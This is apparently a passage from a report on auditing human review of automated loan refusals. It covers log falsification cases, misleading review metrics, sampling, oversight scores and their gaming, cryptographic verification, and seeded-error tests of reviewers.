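An older example, from nuclear power stations, involves no AI. Operators walk through the plant at set times and log the condition of each area. In March 1992 a supervisor at the Seabrook station in New Hampshire compared one operator's log with the security department's card-key records. The operator had logged "SAT", for satisfactory, for areas that the door records showed he had not entered. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) described the case in *Information Notice No. 92-30* (1992) and then had its inspectors look into the problem nationwide. They found at least one discrepancy between logs and door records at about 30 sites, according to the NRC's *Verification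 of Plant Records* (1993).

The door records worked well because the security department kept them for its own purposes, and the operators apparently did not expect anyone to compare them. The records could show that an operator had not entered a room, but not that an operator who entered had looked at the equipment. A bank's record of which payslips an officer opened has the same limitation.

### Figures about reviewers

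Banks and their customers will often want a few summary figures instead of the matched records, but those figures can mislead even when the arithmetic is correct.

The review rate is the easiest figure to distort. Suppose the bank refused 1,000 applications in one month and people reviewed 940 of them. If the bank drops the other 60 from the file, the rate rises from 94 to 100 per cent.

| File | Reviewed | Total | Review rate |
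|---|---|---|---|
| All refusals | 940 | 1,000 | 94% |
| After dropping the unreviewed cases | 940 | 940 | 100% |

An employee could achieve this without forging a review by reclassifying the 60 as "withdrawn", "duplicate" or "test", perhaps in good faith. The auditor should ask for the number of cases under every status and reconcile the full list with the letters.

The bank can also openly count fewer cases in the total. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI in public services, notes that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers. If the bank's software sends only borderline applications to an officer, the bank could truthfully report that officers reviewed 100 per cent of "referred" cases. A reader might not realise that most refusals were never referred.

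A reviewer's name in the log identifies an account, and several people may use one account. The meaning of the signature may also be unclear. According to the NRC, some plant operators believed that signing the log meant only that someone had done the round, even if it wasn't the person who signed. A team leader at the bank might also sign for cases that trainees handled. The auditor can compare the log with shift rotas and building entry records, and ask a few officers what they think their signature means.

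An average is not enough to describe review times. If an officer spends ten seconds on each of 90 cases and half an hour on each of the other ten, the average is over three minutes, but the median, the time for a typical case, is ten seconds.

An average review time sometimes does not describe individual reviews. The *Third Amended Complaint* (2024) in a lawsuit against the US health insurer Cigna alleges that its doctors denied over 300,000 payment requests in two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. It also alleges that they denied requests in batches of hundreds or thousands without opening patient files. If so, the 1.2 seconds is the time spent on a batch divided by the number of requests in it. A doctor who left a batch of 1,000 requests open for eight hours before denying them would average about 29 seconds per request, even without opening any files.

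Cigna disputes this account. Becker's *Cigna sued following ProPublica report on unreviewed batches of denied claims* quotes a spokesperson as saying the press had "grossly mischaracterized" the tool. A federal court let the case proceed in March 2025, according to NFP's *Court Allows Lawsuit Over AI Use in Benefit Denials to Proceed* (2025). Courthouse News explained that a ruling at that stage does not decide whether the allegations are true.

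Auditors can also compare the claimed review times with the available staff. At 20 minutes each, 40,000 reviews would take about 13,300 hours. If the bank's five reviewers each work 1,500 hours a year, they have only 7,500 hours between them, so the claimed average is impossible. The NRC reported a similar problem at one nuclear plant, where operators could not reasonably complete the required rounds in the time allowed, partly because they had to keep changing protective clothing. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that review becomes nominal once the volume of material persistently exceeds reviewers' capacity. The backlog is therefore useful evidence, especially if it stays at zero while applications double.

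*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends comparing the override rate, the share of AI outputs that reviewers reverse, with the AI's measured error rate. On this view, an operator who never overrides a machine known to make errors is not reviewing its outputs. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) points out that a high override rate does not prove good oversight either. Suppose the software wrongly refuses 2,000 of the 40,000 applicants, or 5 per cent. Officers who reversed 5 per cent of refusals at random would match the error rate but correct only about 100 of the 2,000 mistakes.

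*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests auditing a sample of the cases where the reviewer agreed with the AI. Suppose the bank's officers reversed 400 refusals and upheld 39,600. An independent specialist reworks 300 of the upheld refusals and finds 12 wrong, or 4 per cent, which suggests that the officers upheld about 1,600 wrong refusals. Even if all 400 reversals were correct, the officers caught only about one wrong refusal in five. The estimate is rough and relies on the specialist being right, but it is far more informative about the reviews than the 1 per cent override rate. Seeded errors, which are known mistakes placed among the outputs, are another way to measure this.

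*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends checking whether reviewers were able to change outcomes, so the auditor should also compare the reversals with the refusal letters. Management pressure can distort the override rate as well. An officer who has to explain every reversal to a manager, but never an agreement, has a reason to agree.

Escalation rates, the share of cases that reviewers pass to someone more senior, are just as ambiguous. A rate near zero could mean that the cases were easy or that nobody had told the officers how to escalate. A high rate could reflect caution, poor training or a shortage of time. The bank might also count a case as reviewed as soon as an officer escalates it, even if the senior colleague never opens it. An auditor would learn more from following twenty escalated cases to their final decisions than from the rate.

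### What a clean sample can establish

Auditors seldom have time to check every case, so they usually draw a sample. For the bank, an exception would be a refusal letter without an earlier review. If a share *p* of all refusals are exceptions, the chance of finding none in *n* random cases is approximately

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

The auditor does not know *p*, but can work out which values would make a clean sample unlikely. Setting the formula equal to 0.05 gives an upper bound on *p* of about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons who report no complications in a sample of more than 30 patients.

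| Random cases, all clean | 95% upper bound on the exception rate | Exceptions possible among 40,000 refusals |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | about 5% | about 2,000 |
| 300 | about 1% | about 400 |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% | about 40 |

If more than about 5 per cent of refusals had gone unreviewed, a sample of 60 would rarely be clean. The 5 per cent figure is an upper bound, not an estimate of the actual rate. Under PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the sampling standard for auditors of US public companies, 60 cases without an exception may be enough if the auditor can tolerate exceptions in 5 per cent of cases.

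One exception in a sample of 60 raises the upper bound on the exception rate to nearly 8 per cent and contradicts a claim that "every" refusal was reviewed. A sample with no exceptions cannot support that claim, however, because if only one of the 40,000 refusals went unreviewed, a sample of 300 would have less than a 1 per cent chance of including it. Sampling suits a claim such as "at least 99 per cent were reviewed", provided that several conditions hold.

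The auditor needs a complete list to sample from. If the bank has dropped the 60 unreviewed cases from its file of 1,000, any sample from the remaining 940 will contain no unreviewed cases. An auditor who drew 300 would report an upper bound of 1 per cent when the true rate was 6 per cent. A sample of 60 from the full list would have had about a 98 per cent chance of including at least one unreviewed case. The PCAOB notes that auditors cannot find omitted items by sampling recorded ones. To look for unrecorded sales, for example, they can sample shipping documents. At the bank, the auditor could sample the refusal letters in the same way.

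The auditor should also select cases at random from the whole period, so that every case on the list has a chance of being chosen. If the bank chooses the files, or learns a week early which ones the auditor wants, a clean result is weak evidence about the rest. Drawing all 300 cases from one officer's week is also a mistake, even if the week was chosen at random, because the cases will tend to reflect the same faults or good habits. The 3/*n* rule would then make the sample look more informative than it is.

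The auditor should count a missing file as an exception. AUASB, which sets auditing standards in Australia, requires this for any item that auditors cannot test by any suitable method. Suppose the bank cannot find three of 60 files. If the auditor replaces them with three clean ones, the upper bound appears to be 5 per cent, but counting them as exceptions raises it to about 12 per cent. For the same reason, the auditor should fix the sample size in advance and report the first sample, instead of drawing new samples until one is clean.

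Finally, the auditor has to be able to recognise an exception. The formula accounts only for the chance involved in drawing the sample. An auditor who accepts the word "reviewed" in the log as proof of a review could read all 40,000 entries without finding an exception.

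## Computing and recomputing an oversight score

An auditor who has matched and sampled the bank's review records has many figures, such as a review rate, review times and an override rate. An insurer comparing ten banks may prefer one number for each. An oversight score combines the figures under a fixed rule, and the same bank can score near the top of the scale under one rule and near the bottom under another.

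COHESION, which sells software for measuring human oversight, and VaryOn, which designs scores for AI agents, have both published rules of this kind. There is no public evidence that regulators or insurers rely on either score, or that anyone independent of the vendors has validated either. COHESION says regulators cite its specification but does not name any.

### From measurements to a number

The calculation usually has four steps:

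1. Normalise the measurements, which means converting minutes, percentages and counts to a common scale such as 0 to 100.
2. Give each dimension a weight.
3. Aggregate the dimensions into one score.
4. Compare the result with thresholds to reach a verdict.

Normalisation can change the result a great deal. Suppose the bank's officers spend a median of ninety seconds reviewing each refusal. They would score 15 out of 100 if full marks required ten minutes, but 50 if full marks required three.

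COHESION collects data on escalations, review times, reviewers' identities and roles, and overrides. It converts the data into scores on seven dimensions and adds the scores using fixed weights. Suppose the bank scores 90 on six dimensions but 40 on auditability, because many of its review records lack a reviewer's name.

| Dimension | Weight | Score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalation integrity | 18 | 90 | 16.2 |
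| Review cadence | 16 | 90 | 14.4 |
| Decision authority | 15 | 90 | 13.5 |
| Reviewer competence | 14 | 90 | 12.6 |
| Independence | 13 | 90 | 11.7 |
| Auditability | 13 | 40 | 5.2 |
| Override capability | 11 | 90 | 9.9 |
| Total | 100 | | 83.5 |

COHESION multiplies the total by ten, so the bank would score 835 out of 1,000. To pass, the bank must also clear a separate floor on every dimension. If the floor for auditability were 60, the bank would get a "conditional" verdict despite its high total.

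The floors matter because a weighted sum can hide a complete failure. If the bank's officers could not override the software at all but the bank scored 90 on everything else, its total would still be 801. The floor on override capability would prevent a pass, but the verdict would again be "conditional", the same as for a bank that missed one floor by a single point. An insurer should therefore ask for the seven separate scores.

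### Multiplying, or taking the lowest score

VaryOn's *Mandate* (2026) multiplies five components instead of adding them. In the version of 4 March 2026, the formula is

Mandate = 100 × *E* × max(0, 1 − *L*/*L*ₘₐₓ) × *V* × *Q* × *R*

*E* is the share of overrides that the system obeys, adjusted for how fully it carries them out. *L* is the time a person takes to intervene, and *L*ₘₐₓ is the time before the action becomes irreversible. *V* is the share of steps in a chain of AI agents that the person can see. *Q* falls as the person becomes complacent, and *R* measures how accurately people escalate cases.

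VaryOn's worked example is a customer-service agent with a chain of three steps, two of them visible to the overseer:

100 × 0.95 × 0.93 × 0.67 × 0.80 × 0.88 ≈ 42

VaryOn labels this result "High Risk", although three of the five components are close to 0.9 or higher.

VaryOn's *Quantifying Human Oversight* (January 2026) gives a different formula. It also multiplies five components, but scores each from 0 to 100 and defines some of them differently. To measure visibility, for example, assessors ask overseers to predict what the system will do next. The bank's loan software has only one step, so the March version would give it full marks for visibility even if officers saw only a score. Those officers might do badly on the January test. The labels differ too. A score of 42 means "partial compliance" in the January version and "High Risk" in the March version. Anyone who quotes a Mandate score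 therefore has to say which version produced it.

A third rule takes the lowest component as the score. VaryOn uses it for Convergence, which is meant to detect price-fixing among AI agents. In the January version of Mandate, VaryOn combines two rules by multiplying the components for each type of action and then reporting the score of the worst type. In a series of papers called *The Human Layer*, Noureddine proposes floor-based scoring for human oversight, to stop organisations from averaging away their weaknesses.

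Applying the three rules to COHESION's seven dimensions shows how far apart they are.

| Rule | Six scores of 90, auditability 40 | All seven at 90 | Six scores of 90, override capability 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 83.5 | 90 | 80.1 |
| Multiplication | 21.3 | 47.8 | 0 |
| Lowest score | 40 | 90 | 0 |

Multiplying the scores would make sense if each were the probability that one link in a chain works and the links failed independently, because the product would then be the probability that the whole chain works. But a score of 90 for reviewer competence is not a probability, and one staff shortage could lower several scores at once. Multiplication also lowers the result whenever a scheme adds a dimension on which the bank scores below 100. With Mandate's five components, a bank would need about 93 on each to reach 70, the score VaryOn treats as sufficient for high-risk systems.

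The lowest-score rule is easy to understand and identifies what to fix, but it gives the same score of 40 to a bank with one weak dimension and a bank with seven.

A weighted geometric mean is a milder form of multiplication that first raises each score to the power of its weight. VaryOn's *Measurement for AI Frontiers* lists this rule for another of its scores and calls it "non-compensatory", meaning strengths cannot make up for weaknesses. Yet in the worked example the rule gives 81.0, only 2.5 points below the weighted sum. It lowers the result sharply only when a score is close to zero.

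### Who justifies the weights and floors

COHESION does not explain on its scoring pages why escalation has a weight of 18 and override capability only 11. In this example the weights make little difference, since equal weights would give 82.9 instead of 83.5. The floors matter more because they can decide the verdict.

COHESION set its floors so that nineteen documented oversight failures would fall below them, so those cases cannot also be used to test the floors. Even if nineteen new failures had all fallen below, the true share of failures that score above the floors could still be as high as about 15 per cent. A useful test would also include well-run review desks, because a floor of 100 would catch every failure but also reject almost every other desk.

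VaryOn says its threshold of 70 matches what "Article 14 working groups" have indicated is sufficient. Its only reference for this is the AI Act, which contains no such number. The European standard on human oversight is still a draft.

A scheme can also give every dimension the same weight. *trustSense* (Kioskli, Fotis and colleagues, 2025) does this in a questionnaire that scores the maturity of teams working with AI, for transparency and to avoid subjective bias. Equal weights are still a judgement, because they make a team's innovation count as much as its integrity. The paper suggests that later versions could use structured methods for choosing weights, including rounds of expert feedback.

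Customers may also influence the rules. COHESION's *Measurable human oversight. Priced for the buyers who need it* offered ten "design partner" places at $4,900 each, and the company says that these partners shape the next minor version of its specification. Their influence is limited because the weights stay fixed within a major version, but a bank that expects to be scored still has an interest in lenient rules. A regulator or standards body would therefore be a more credible author. A listing in a public catalogue is no substitute for rules written by such a body, since the OECD, for example, states that it does not vet or endorse the tools it lists. Its *Judgment Assurance* entry, for another oversight maturity scheme, shows no use cases.

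### Showing the uncertainty

The score of 83.5 is less precise than it looks if some of its inputs are rough estimates. Suppose the bank's 90 for reviewer competence comes from a test in which officers caught 18 of 20 planted errors. With so few errors, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true detection rate runs from about 68 to 99 per cent. The weighted sum could then range from 80.5 to 84.7 and the product from about 16 to 23, while the lowest score would stay at 40.

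The bank could publish such a range alongside the score and say how the result changes under other reasonable weights. It should also disclose any value it assumed rather than measured. If an operator has no history of overrides and no test results, the March version of Mandate sets override effectiveness to 0.50 and flags it for assessment. In VaryOn's customer-service example, that default would cut the score from 42 to 22, even though nobody had found a fault in the override.

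### Getting the same number twice

Recomputation means running the published scoring rule again on the same inputs to see whether the same score results. For the bank, it could work as follows:

1. The scheme publishes the whole formula, including the normalisation, the floors, and the rules for rounding and missing data.
2. It fixes the version of the code and publishes the code's hash.
3. The bank freezes the inputs by making a copy that nobody will edit and recording its hash.
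4. The scorer signs the result together with both hashes.
5. A second party checks the hashes, runs the calculation and compares its result with the signed one.

The second party will notice if someone at the bank changes 835 to 885 in a brochure or if the scorer used the wrong weight for auditability. But if both parties run the same faulty program, they will get the same wrong answer, so the second party learns more by writing its own program from the published formula.

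Recomputation cannot detect false inputs. Suppose a scheme gives full marks for ten-minute reviews, and a manager changes the median review time from ninety seconds to nine minutes before the bank freezes the data. The score for that measure rises from 15 to 90, and an honest second party will reproduce the 90 exactly. The second party will also reproduce the bank's score if the bank has left unreviewed refusals out of the file.

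The scoring functions also have to be deterministic, meaning the same inputs always give the same output. COHESION says its functions are. Determinism would be harder to achieve if a language model graded the officers' written reasons. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) ran the same compressed language model on three computer set-ups and got accuracies of 48.6, 51.4 and 52.6 per cent on one benchmark. They attribute the small differences to randomness in how the model chooses words.

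A signature can be valid even if nobody has recomputed the score. COHESION's *API Reference* describes a signed envelope that contains the score, a hash and a timestamp, and a service that verifies the chain of signatures "without re-scoring". Verification can reveal that someone altered a score after COHESION issued it, but not that COHESION miscalculated it.

Recomputation also requires someone to keep the inputs. COHESION says it reduces the data to dimension scores before storing them, so an auditor could check the bank's score of 40 for auditability only if the bank had kept its own frozen copy of the data. The trustSense server keeps only a running total and a count for each team and discards individual answers to protect staff, so an auditor could repeat the final division but not the scoring of any answer.

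### Scoring in attested hardware

Review records contain personal data about applicants and staff, so the bank may be unable to give an insurer a copy. One solution is to run the calculation in a trusted execution environment, or enclave. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains that the processor isolates an enclave from the rest of the computer and encrypts its memory, so that even the operating system cannot read it.

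The bank and the insurer would first agree on the scoring code. The enclave loads the code, and in a step called remote attestation, the processor signs a report containing the code's hash and a fresh random number from the insurer. The insurer checks the signature and the hash, and uses the random number to confirm that the report is new. The bank then sends its encrypted records to the enclave, which releases only the score and a signed statement linking the score to the code and the inputs.

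Schnabl and colleagues built a system of this kind for testing AI models. An auditor supplies confidential test questions, a company supplies a confidential model, and neither sees the other's material. Running the model in the enclave cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens (word fragments), against $2.61 on a similar ordinary processor and $0.12 on a graphics chip. Schnabl and colleagues expect graphics chips with built-in enclave support to reduce the overhead to about five times.

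The bank's calculation would be much lighter than running a language model because it involves only counting and averaging. *Polars inside Intel SGX2 Enclaves* (2026) measured ordinary data analysis on tables of about 22 to 73 gigabytes. The enclave made the analysis about one and a half times slower overall, though loading the tables took up to four times as long. A year's 40,000 reviews would be a far smaller file.

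A vendor may also want to hide its scoring code from the bank. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (Thijsman, Sebrechts and colleagues, 2026) adds a second layer of isolation so that two parties who distrust each other can work in one enclave. The slowdown ranged from negligible to about twofold. The insurer could then confirm that the agreed code ran, but if the vendor also hid the code from the insurer, the insurer would not know what the score meant.

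All these systems rely on the hardware maker, and researchers have repeatedly found weaknesses in enclaves. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several makers' hardware. That makes a false result harder to produce, but a single broken enclave could leak the data.

Another weakness is that most attestation checks a system only when it starts, so it can miss unauthorised code loaded later, as Spina, Warner and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments*. They propose repeated checks while the system runs. For an annual score, the bank could reduce the risk by starting a fresh enclave for each calculation and shutting it down afterwards.

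### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets the bank convince an insurer that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data. *PoneglyphDB* (2024) gives the example of proving the average of a set of salaries while keeping each salary secret. The insurer relies on mathematics rather than on trust in a chip maker.

The bank first publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the data without revealing them. In *VerfGraph* (2026), a system for proving answers to database queries, the data owner publishes the commitment before anyone asks a question. The owner then has a negligible chance of getting a false answer about the committed data accepted. The bank could likewise commit to its records before it learns what an auditor will examine.

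One common type, the Pedersen commitment, suits a weighted sum particularly well. The bank commits to each dimension score *s*ᵢ by publishing

*C*ᵢ = *s*ᵢ*G* + *r*ᵢ*H*

where *G* and *H* are fixed public elements of a mathematical group and *r*ᵢ is a secret random number that hides the score. The insurer can multiply each commitment by its public weight *w*ᵢ and add the results:

Σ*w*ᵢ*C*ᵢ = (Σ*w*ᵢ*s*ᵢ)*G* + (Σ*w*ᵢ*r*ᵢ)*H*

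The insurer now has a commitment to the weighted sum, which it calculated without seeing any of the seven scores. The weights add up to 100, so the hidden number is 100 times the overall score, or 8,350 for the bank in the example. To show that it scored at least 70, the bank proves that 8,350 − 7,000 is not negative. It can prove in the same way that the score for each dimension is at or above its floor. Mandate's formula would need a more complicated proof, because Pedersen commitments can be added together but not multiplied.

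*Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (Gopalakrishna, 2026) used this method to prove that a client's order was below a limit without revealing the amount. Creating a proof took 6.2 milliseconds, checking it took 1.0 millisecond, and the proof was 608 bytes. At that speed, the bank would need about 50 milliseconds to prove that it had cleared seven floors and the overall threshold.

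Proving that the seven scores follow from thousands of review records would take much longer. *Zero-Knowledge Audit for Internet of Agents* (2025) found that proving time grew faster than the number of messages in the log. In *Balancing Privacy and Compliance in DeFi* (2026), proving that a financial transaction complied with its rules took 1.05 to 1.41 seconds under one proof system and about 14 to 24 seconds under another. *FairZK* (2025) took 343 seconds to prove a fairness measure for a model with 47 million parameters.

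The bank would do most of this computing. In *Confidentiality-Preserving Verifiable Business Processes through Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2025), generating proofs accounted for 99.6 per cent of the running time. In *zkSTAR* (2025), which lets a utility prove to a regulator that it monitors its network for attacks, nearly all checks took less than 1.5 seconds. None of these systems scored human oversight, so their timings give only a rough idea of how long a bank's computing would take. For an annual score, even several hours might be acceptable.

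Neither method corrects false records. Gopalakrishna stresses that a proof applies to the committed value, which may differ from the value in the organisation's own system. His remedy combines a proof with an enclave's attestation to show that a particular program read the value. He tested it only with a mock attestation authority. If the bank's review software had recorded a false review, the program would still read it as recorded.

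### Whether a high score means good oversight

The EDPS (2025), the EU's data protection supervisor, calls oversight effective when human involvement has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes. Gaube and colleagues say it must also reduce the risks that human interventions introduce, such as an officer overturning a correct refusal. COHESION's dimensions instead cover people and processes, and it explicitly leaves out the accuracy of the AI system. A bank could therefore earn a high score even if its officers missed most wrong refusals.

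Some components could reward the wrong behaviour. Mandate gives more points for faster intervention. Suppose the bank's refusal letters go out six hours after the software produces a score. An officer who takes ninety seconds to spot and reverse a wrong refusal earns 0.996 for speed, and one who takes half an hour earns 0.917. The time limit makes sense for a vehicle or a trading system, but for loan refusals it slightly favours haste.

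The formula for engagement quality is also more lenient than it looks:

*Q* = 1 / (1 + complacency score)

VaryOn limits all inputs to between 0 and 1. If that includes the complacency score, *Q* cannot fall below 0.5, and an officer who pays no attention would only halve the result. VaryOn's claim that a failure in any one component brings the score to zero would then be wrong for the component that matters most at a review desk.

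To validate a score, researchers would need to compare it across many organisations with an independent measure of results, such as how many planted errors reviewers catch. If reviewers at organisations with higher scores caught no more errors, the score would be a poor guide to effective oversight.

The published evidence falls well short of this. VaryOn reports a median Mandate score of 28 across 50 organisations, which shows that most did badly under its formula but not that the formula is right. An early version of VaryOn's homepage marked Mandate as "coming soon", and a later version does not list it. COHESION argues that reviewers gradually stop exercising independent judgement, and shows a curve, which it labels "illustrative", falling to 22 per cent after 18 months.

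Kioskli and colleagues, who all work for the company behind trustSense, submitted scripted answers to the tool and found that more mature profiles got higher scores. This tests the tool's arithmetic. They also tried it at one European healthcare provider, where a technical team scored 3.9 out of 5 and a cybersecurity team 3.5. Three months after training and mentoring, scores on the weak dimensions had risen by 0.3 to 0.4 points.

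The staff had rated themselves both times, so they may have improved or just learned which answers scored well. Kioskli and colleagues acknowledge that answers may be biased and that they lack longer-term evidence linking scores to outcomes such as fewer incidents.

### Gaming a known formula

Recomputation requires a public formula, but the bank can also use that formula to work out which changes earn the most points. In the worked example, raising escalation integrity from 90 to 100 adds 1.8 points to the weighted sum, while raising auditability from 40 to 50 adds only 1.3. A manager who cares only about the total would therefore improve the escalation process and leave the review records incomplete.

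Under the other rules, the manager would have more reason to improve the records than the escalation process. Under multiplication, the better escalation process would raise the score from 21.3 to 23.6, and the better records would raise it to 26.6. Under the lowest-score rule, only the better records would raise the score. COHESION's floors have a similar effect, but only until auditability reaches its floor.

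VaryOn has considered several ways an operator might cheat, including escalating every case so as never to miss a serious one. The March version counters this with the F1 score, which combines the share of escalations that were necessary with the share of necessary escalations that people made. If 100 of 1,000 cases need escalation and the bank escalates all 1,000, its F1 score is only 0.18. But to calculate this score, someone has to know which 100 cases needed escalation.

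VaryOn also checks for variation in reviewers' behaviour, because an inattentive person may respond to every case the same way. Officers who know this could fake the variation, just as they could leave files open to lengthen their review times.

A scheme can publish its formula and still keep the test cases secret. Before the year begins, the auditor could choose which weeks to examine and which planted errors to use, then publish a hash of the list with a long random number added to prevent guessing. After the year ends, the auditor would reveal the list and the number so that anyone could check them against the hash. The bank would know how the score works but not which reviews would count, and the auditor could not swap the cases after seeing the results.

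## Testing whether reviewers catch errors

An auditor can test whether reviewers catch errors by secretly planting some among the bank's refusals. Even complete review records do not show this. L. Meyer's record for case 102, for example, may be complete and match a refusal letter, but it does not show whether Meyer would have noticed if the software had read a monthly income of €3,400 as €340.

Signs of extra effort do not show that reviewers caught the errors either. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, observed people checking code that an AI agent had written, some of it with a hidden defect. In 65 of 71 attempts at the defective tasks, participants did more than the required check, for example by running the code again or asking the agent to look for mistakes. They fixed the defect in only 28 of the 71. A log would have recorded extra checking in at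 least 37 of the 43 failed attempts.

### Checklists and empirical tests

As Langer and colleagues point out, a checklist is cheap but can miss ineffective oversight, while an empirical test is costly and specific to one workplace. A checklist also has no obvious stopping point, because it could go on to specify the officers' skills or the maximum length of a shift.

Researchers can use an empirical test to measure how many errors officers catch and to compare two versions of the review screen. The test requires people experienced in running studies on human behaviour, such as psychologists, and one study is often not enough for a reliable conclusion.

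Langer and colleagues would combine the checklist with testing by running tests where the checklist gives no clear result. It might work better to use the checklist to rule out banks whose oversight could not work, such as one whose officers cannot reverse a refusal, and to run at least a small test at the others.

### How to run a seeded-error test

At the bank, a seeded error would be a refusal that the tester knows is wrong. ICO's *Human review*, guidance from the UK data-protection regulator, includes a version of this among its optional measures: "mystery shopping", which involves giving reviewers deliberately misleading information to make sure their input is meaningful.

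The tester first chooses errors that the software really makes, which can come from complaints, past reversals and wrong refusals that a specialist has found. Each type of error should come in easy and hard versions. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that review scientific papers, varied the severity of each type at random. It put four errors in every altered paper, so its results could not show whether the other errors affected detection. The bank can avoid this problem by planting only one error in each loan file.

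The tester then puts the planted cases into the officers' normal queue. The tester could copy an approved application from a customer who repaid the loan, change the identifying details, and have the software display "refuse" with plausible reasons. The tester should also plant refusals that are known to be correct, including some that look odd, such as the refusal of a high earner with a recent default. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) recommends a similar mix for tests of how people use AI, because scoring only the errors people catch rewards them for distrusting the AI whether or not it is right.

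Planting too many errors makes officers look better at catching them than they are. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that as targets became more common, people missed fewer of them but raised more false alarms. In one of its studies, people missed more than half the targets when targets made up 10 per cent of the items. Fifty seeded errors spread over the bank's year would add only one error to every 800 refusals, which should barely change how officers work.

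No real applicant should be harmed by the test. If the tester invents applicants, the bank has to block the letters to them and keep their applications out of its lending statistics and the data it uses to retrain the model. If the tester alters the software's output on a live application, someone has to restore the right output before the letter goes out, even if the officer missed the error. An auditor who later matches reviews to letters will find some reviews without letters, so the tester needs to keep a list of planted cases to explain them.

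For each planted case, the tester records the officer's decision and the reason for it. An officer who reverses a refusal because the applicant has a reputable employer has not detected a misread income. Recording how far the officer got towards finding and correcting the error also helps. In 35 of the 71 attempts that Dissanayake and colleagues studied, participants produced evidence that exposed the defect. In five of those they did not recognise what it meant, and in four more they recognised the defect but failed to fix it.

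Finally, the tester reports the results by type of error. The bank's might look like this:

| Planted error | Planted | Caught | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software misread the income | 16 | 15 | 94% |
| Another person's debt in the file | 14 | 12 | 86% |
| Software left out a second income | 20 | 8 | 40% |
| All | 50 | 35 | 70% |

Reviewers caught 70 per cent of errors overall but had a serious weakness with omissions. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and found a similar weakness in AI systems. The best system caught 71 errors. Every system missed the same seven, all of them omissions. People may also find omissions hard to catch, because nothing on the screen looks wrong.

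The bank's figures are imprecise. For 35 catches out of 50, the 95 per cent interval for the true hit rate is roughly 56 to 81 per cent, and for the omissions alone it is about 22 to 61 per cent. These ranges are too narrow if one careless officer made most of the misses, because the calculation treats each planted error as independent.

### Hits, false alarms and sensitivity

The hit rate, *H*, is the share of planted errors that officers catch. The false-alarm rate, *F*, is the share of correct refusals that they overturn. Both are needed to judge an officer's accuracy, because an officer who overturned every refusal would have a perfect hit rate. Litvak did not measure false alarms, so a system could have scored well by flagging almost everything.

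Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise, combines the two rates into a measure of sensitivity:

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

The function *z* converts a rate into a number of standard deviations from the mean of the normal distribution. Suppose the officers caught 70 per cent of the planted errors and overturned 10 of 100 planted correct refusals. Then *z*(0.70) is about 0.52 and *z*(0.10) is about −1.28, so *d*′ is about 1.8. A *d*′ of zero would mean that they overturned correct refusals as often as wrong ones.

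The theory measures an officer's readiness to overturn refusals separately, with the criterion:

*c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

Here *c* is about 0.38. A positive value means that the officers lean towards leaving the software's decision alone.

Another team might catch 90 per cent of the errors but overturn 30 per cent of the correct refusals. Its *d*′ would also be 1.8, but its *c* would be −0.38. This team is no better at telling wrong refusals from correct ones, but it overturns more of both. Whether that is preferable depends on how common wrong refusals are and how their harm compares with the cost of a bad loan.

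If there are few planted errors, an officer may catch all of them, and *z* is infinite for a rate of 100 per cent. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* describes a standard correction, which adds half to the number of catches and one to the number of errors. Five catches out of five then become 5.5 out of 6, or 92 per cent. The tester corrects the false-alarm count the same way.

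### What a low override rate means

A seeded-error test also helps to show whether the bank's override rate of 1 per cent reflects good software or inattentive officers. If a share *p* of refusals is wrong, the override rate, *r*, should be

*r* = *Hp* + *F*(1 − *p*)

which gives

*p* = (*r* − *F*) / (*H* − *F*)

Suppose the officers wrongly overturn 0.2 per cent of correct refusals. The same override rate could then result whether they catch 70 per cent of errors or only 20 per cent. In the first case, about 1.1 per cent of refusals were wrong before the review, and about 140 applicants were still wrongly refused after it. In the second, about 4 per cent were wrong before the review, and about 1,300 applicants were still wrongly refused after it.

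The formula can also show that a test is misleading. Officers with a hit rate of 70 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent would reverse at least 10 per cent of all refusals. At this bank they reversed only 1 per cent, so the formula gives a negative share of wrong refusals, which is impossible. Either the planted cases were unlike ordinary ones, or the officers behaved differently during the test.

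### Experiments on people checking AI

Dissanayake and colleagues tested 36 people with at least basic Python programming skills. Each completed six short tasks with an AI coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it failed a visible check, and in two it passed the check but contained a silent defect. One silent defect made a billing program ignore refunds. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality.

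Participants fixed 39 per cent of the silent defects. The rate ranged from 8 per cent on the hardest task to 75 per cent on the billing task, so a tester can raise or lower the result by choosing easier or harder errors. In 34 of the 43 failures, participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Asking loan officers how sure they are would therefore be a poor substitute for testing them.

Skill in the underlying work seemed to matter more than familiarity with AI. The six beginners fixed 17 per cent of the defects and the seven advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent, while experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. These were short laboratory tasks with little at stake, so the percentages are weak evidence of how many errors a loan officer would catch.

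Doctors may also follow bad advice even after being trained to question it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training on AI. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the doctors received the recommendations unchanged, while the other half received a set in which the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six.

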